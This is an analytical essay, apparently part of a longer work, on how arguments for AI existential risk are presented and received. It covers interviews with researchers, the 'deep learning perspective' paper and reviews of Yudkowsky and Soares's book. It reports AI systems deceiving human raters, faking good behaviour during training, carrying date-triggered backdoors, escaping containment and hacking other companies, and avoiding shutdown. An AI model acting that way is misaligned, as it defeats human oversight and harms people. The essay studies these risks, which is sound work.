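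The main objection to this conclusion is that the introductions differed in their claims as well as their presentation. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and don't explicitly claim that AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith and Cotra are the most direct about that danger. Researchers may have preferred Steinhardt because he asked them to believe less. Gates's talk is some evidence against this explanation, since it is entirely about alignment and catastrophic risk and still came second. But it mostly reports the views of other machine-learning researchers, including their objections, so researchers in the audience could easily agree with much of it.

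Everybody also saw the material in the same order, with Carlsmith right after Steinhardt, and knew who had written each piece. A larger study could separate these influences by giving each researcher one of four versions of the same text, without the author's name. The versions would be either technical or philosophical in style, with either a mild or a catastrophic conclusion. The study should also include a question about how much the text changed the researcher's mind, which the pilot didn't.

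On LessWrong, some readers of the results suggested starting researchers on uncontroversial material and letting them work out the implications themselves. Another reader found this frightening, because a community that chooses arguments for how well they persuade will do so whether or not its conclusion is true. The worry is justified, because picking the best-liked introduction probably raises both s and f, the chances in the reading rule that a true claim and a false one will convince the reader. A critic can then learn less from colleagues finding it convincing.

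### Conversations with 97 researchers

The talk that came second in the pilot was based on one-to-one interviews Gates held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates had found 92 of them through papers submitted to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates asked what they thought of two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was a plain-language version of instrumental convergence, that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

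Opinion was divided on both arguments. Doubters of the first often said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or would catch it in testing. Others pointed out that people don't share each other's goals perfectly either. Doubters of the second mostly expected designers to choose a training objective that didn't create the incentive, or expected humans or other AI systems to keep watch. A defender could answer each of these specific objections without asking anyone to read more.

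Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. The first figure is hard to interpret. A researcher who became surer that the arguments fail could also report a lasting effect, and some people may have wanted to please an interviewer they liked. There was no comparison group, and AI advanced quickly in 2022, so some researchers would have thought more about the subject anyway. Reports of new actions are probably more reliable, because a person has to have a specific action in mind.

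Gates also asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 of them, or 41 per cent, said yes. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have done so. If none of the 39 interviewees Gates did not ask had changed their mind, the share would be 25 per cent.

Even 25 per cent would be a better result than in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, where sceptics spent eight weeks on the question and hardly changed their views. This is probably partly because the institute had recruited people with firm opinions, whereas Gates's impression was that most of the people who revised their views on when human-level AI would arrive hadn't thought about it before. Of the 30 researchers who at some point said human-level AI would never come, nine ended up giving a date.

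Field's small 2025 experiment, in which a five-minute text had no clear effect, is probably the best test of written arguments since then. Late that year, MIRI said it needed to hire someone to measure which arguments and formats work.

### The case in the language of deep learning

Gates and Burns had asked for papers that supporters could forward to researchers. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann wrote one that covers the whole case, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They complain that earlier writers either used abstract concepts from an older kind of AI or discussed modern methods very informally, so readers couldn't tell whether the arguments applied to the systems companies were building.

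A developer can make an AI by training a large network to predict data such as text, then adjusting it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of its behaviour determine its reward. OpenAI made GPT-4 in roughly this way. Ngo and colleagues argue that three problems will follow if developers use the same method on much more capable systems.

People giving feedback can reward only what looks good to them. In a 2017 experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a robot claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. A system that has information about how people are training it could go further, by behaving well in general and exploiting their mistakes only when it predicts that nobody will notice. Ngo and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4 hard questions about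 its own design and training, and it got 85 per cent right, so models already have some of the knowledge this would take.

The second problem is that networks can learn unintended goals that carry over to new situations, as the CoinRun agent did. Intended goals can carry over too. An OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in English also followed them in French. Ngo and colleagues expect goals to carry over to longer and more ambitious tasks, and training to favour the goals that most consistently match reward. Convincing the human rater may match reward more consistently than telling the truth.

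The third is instrumental convergence, which Ngo and colleagues apply to training itself. A system with ambitious goals of its own would have a reason to behave well during training, because people would be more likely to deploy it and training would be less likely to change its goals. Good results in training would then reveal little about how it would behave afterwards. Ngo and colleagues later added a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to misbehave when the date suggested that they were in use. The behaviour often survived safety training, but the experiment does not show that it would arise by itself.

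A machine-learning researcher can check this much more easily than the Sequences, because each step refers to experiments and a sceptic can say which ones don't generalise. The conclusion is also weaker than that of the ruin argument. Ngo and colleagues say that AI "could" learn these things unless people make a substantial effort to prevent it, and that it might then irreversibly undermine human control. They outline only briefly how, because they think the details are very hard to predict, and they consider the risk unacceptable even if nobody can identify a specific path. A critic who doubts that last step will get more from Soares's review of Carlsmith's report.

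They also defend reasoning about problems nobody has clearly observed yet. Networks are too opaque for formal guarantees, new abilities can appear with little warning, and AI is speeding up AI research, so waiting for clear evidence could mean waiting too long. This is a fair reply to the complaint about speculation, although it is a better reason to study a danger than to be confident that the danger is real.

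ICLR, one of the three conferences in the pilot, accepted the paper for 2024, so its reviewers considered the subject worth discussing, though they didn't necessarily agree with the paper. The paper came too late for the pilot, so it has no rating to compare with Steinhardt's. Field's survey suggests that the paper's vocabulary still wasn't common knowledge by 2025.

### A book for everybody else

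On 16 September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a full statement of their organisation's case. At an ordinary page length, its 256 pages would come to 60,000 to 75,000 words, or four to five hours of reading. That is not much longer than the 50,000 words of authorised reply that Karnofsky had offered to read from the organisation in 2012.

Kraus (2025) summarises Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Engineers grow a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers that nobody can read, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to act as if it wants things, the way a chess program acts as if it wants to win. Engineers can't reliably choose those wants, just as evolution didn't make people want only what helps them reproduce. A system much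 more capable than humanity would have little reason to keep people alive, and people couldn't stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must halt all work that could lead to such a system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for people who had never read a blog post about AI. According to Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, every chapter opens with a parable. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world.

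MIRI also published a long online supplement, with a page for each chapter. MIRI's *Resources for Introduction* explains that the supplement contains a lot of material, that nobody needs to read it from end to end, and that the book stands alone and is meant "to cover the entire core argument". The pages leave out questions that the book has already answered. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 1*, for example, refers readers to the book on whether machines can become smarter than people at all. A critic with one objection may therefore have to look in both places. For people who wanted something free and shorter, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, offered a statement that takes about half an hour to read. Its main claims are:

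1. AI capabilities don't stop at the human level.
2. Superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. Building superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
5. A sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares are among its six authors. The first four claims come close to the numbered and endorsed argument that Chalmers asked for two years earlier.

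*IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong post, put the book at number seven on the *New York Times* list for combined print and electronic non-fiction, and at number eight for hardcovers. MIRI (2025) reported that interviews with the two authors had reached millions of viewers, that some members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, and that producing and promoting it had cost far more than it earned. MIRI was raising money at the time, so it had a reason to describe the book's effect generously, though it admitted that it was too early to judge. Many more people probably saw an interview than read the book, and the interviews gave an even shorter version of the argument.

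Reviewers disagreed about the writing almost as much as about the argument. *The Guardian* praised the book's clarity, while the *New York Times* reviewer compared it to a Scientology manual. Transformer's *Book Review* said it should have been a wake-up call but called it "such a chore to read". *New Scientist* found the book extremely readable but its argument fatally flawed. Linß (2026), in *Maschine gegen Mensch*, a review for a German news agency, was more persuaded and found the authors' explanation of their fears plausible. *Book Review*, by a reviewer who already shared most of the book's views, considered it the best long explanation for newcomers but would have added "probably" to its title.

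### Gaps in the book and gaps in the argument

Some reviewers complained that the book left things out. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a sympathetic reviewer was disappointed not to find a detailed account of how modern AI works and why current safety methods would probably fail. A supplement can fix an omission like this, but not a mistake in the argument. To tell which of the two an objection has identified, a critic has to read the supplement's answer and check whether the objection still holds.

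Kraus quoted the supplement on several points. Collier (2025), who belongs to Yudkowsky's community and also worries about superintelligence, reviewed the book in *More Was Possible*. Duncan Sabien of MIRI answered some of Collier's points in the comments on MIRI's fundraising post. The table shows what happened to six objections.

| Objection | Reply from the MIRI side | What remains |
|---|---|---|
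| AI learns from human writing, so its values may be partly human (Collier) | Sabien refers readers to the supplement for chapters 2, 3 and 4, and says the book covers this too | Whether the reply is right |
| AI could help to solve alignment (Kraus) | People can't tell which proposed solutions are right | Kraus thinks this is too bold |
| Other AI systems could stop a dangerous one (Kraus) | They might work together and leave humans out | Whether they would be aligned well enough not to |
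| Public alarm could lead to regulation in time (Kraus) | Humanity isn't good at responding to shocks | Kraus says this would need a book of its own |
| Unlike evolution, engineers can stop, test and adjust (Kraus) | The supplement concedes that some comparisons make alignment look easier | How far testing can control what an AI wants |
| If progress is gradual, lessons from weaker systems will carry over (both) | A system that could kill everyone operates under different conditions | Why the change should be so sharp |

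The first objection is mostly about an omission, since a critic can find the answer and argue with it. The next three may have started as objections to omissions too, but Kraus read the answers and still disagreed, so they are now objections to the argument itself. The last two deserve more attention because the case depends heavily on them.

Christiano had made a stronger version of the fifth in 2022. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders select for the traits they want. He expected that humans carefully bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would be friendly at least up to the present range of human ability, and perhaps far beyond it. A LessWrong commenter looked for an answer on the supplement's page for chapter 4 and couldn't find one.

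Sabien offered one in reply, as a personal view. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't distinguish orange from green, so natural selection never acted on how the fur looks to humans. Training likewise controls only what developers test, and an AI can vary in many more ways than a dog can. The commenter answered that training favours simple solutions, so the many possible systems that pass a test aren't equally likely, and the important question is whether the simplest one is dangerous. Sabien agreed that the preference for simplicity exists but thought it too weak to remove the problem. The tiger example shows that selection can leave a trait uncontrolled, but it gives no reason to expect that an AI's uncontrolled traits would be lethal, which Christiano disputes.

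The sixth objection is about fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier thinks this is convincing only if a superintelligence will be so unlike earlier systems that studying them is useless, and complains that fast takeoff gets two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Kraus, who had also consulted the supplement, couldn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares expected a superintelligence to differ so sharply from earlier systems, and had to guess that they had a sudden jump in mind.

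Yudkowsky is right that even gradual progress must eventually produce the first system able to kill everyone. But if that system differs only a little from its predecessor, the methods that worked on the predecessor have a good chance of working again. The danger would remain, but it would be much harder to justify the near-certainty Yudkowsky expressed when he told a journalist their chance of dying because of AI was 99.5 per cent.

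Collier also noticed that Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006, when he expected people to write AI by hand, that its values would be alien. The new book draws the same conclusion from the fact that engineers grow AI instead. Sabien replied that the method was never essential to the argument and that growing AI only makes things worse. A conclusion can have more than one reason behind it, but if the way engineers train AI can count as evidence for danger, encouraging results from that training should count against it. Collier complains that the authors use facts about present systems when these help their argument and call them irrelevant when they don't.

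Kraus also asked what would happen before anyone built a superhuman AI, and there is now some early evidence. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis as soon as its training ends, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Kraus thought this implausible. AI has since reached that level in mathematics, as Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude shows, and by then the leading companies were testing their models. But *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026) recounts that AI agents at OpenAI had reached the internet in the spring and begun hacking other companies in July, and that OpenAI's first public account understated what had happened. On how well companies would contain their systems, the story was somewhat more accurate than Kraus. Kraus was right that people would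 notice, since outsiders had identified AI as the culprit and published details by August.

### Whether the book ended the demand to read more

The book gave critics a specific text to respond to. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, say it comes closer than anything else to "a canonical case for AI doom" and direct their criticism at it. Kraus and Collier could also quote particular chapters, whereas any of these critics would have found it harder to quote from a million words of blog posts.

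People on both sides still told readers to read something else. Collier, who found the book less coherent than Yudkowsky's earlier work, advises anyone who wants to know why Yudkowsky expects everyone to die to "just read his old blog posts", even though they are long. This repeats the advice to "Read the Sequences", although Collier is a critic of the book. Collier also thinks the shorter version lost the explanation of fast takeoff that had made the longer one consistent, which supports the worry about distillation.

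Sabien's reply to Collier was more helpful than the old slogan because it named three chapters of the supplement. But the chapters are long, and Sabien didn't say which passage answers the point about human writing. Sabien also suggested that Collier might not have read the book properly. Other commenters changed the subject to how well MIRI had predicted the development of AI, which reading the supplement would not settle.

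*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by a writer who had assumed that technology companies wouldn't kill everyone because it wouldn't be profitable. The book made the writer more worried, but not convinced. The writer had deliberately done little further research, and says that strong arguments may exist but aren't in the book or its supplement. A defender can answer this limited public rejection by producing the missing argument.

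MIRI says the book covers the entire core argument, which should make such answers easier to judge. If it does, the argument either works without fast takeoff or has a gap. Yudkowsky says it works without fast takeoff. In that case, defenders can't answer Collier and Kraus by sending them to the old posts about it. They have to explain, from the book or in a few new pages, why lessons from weaker systems wouldn't carry over when progress is gradual.
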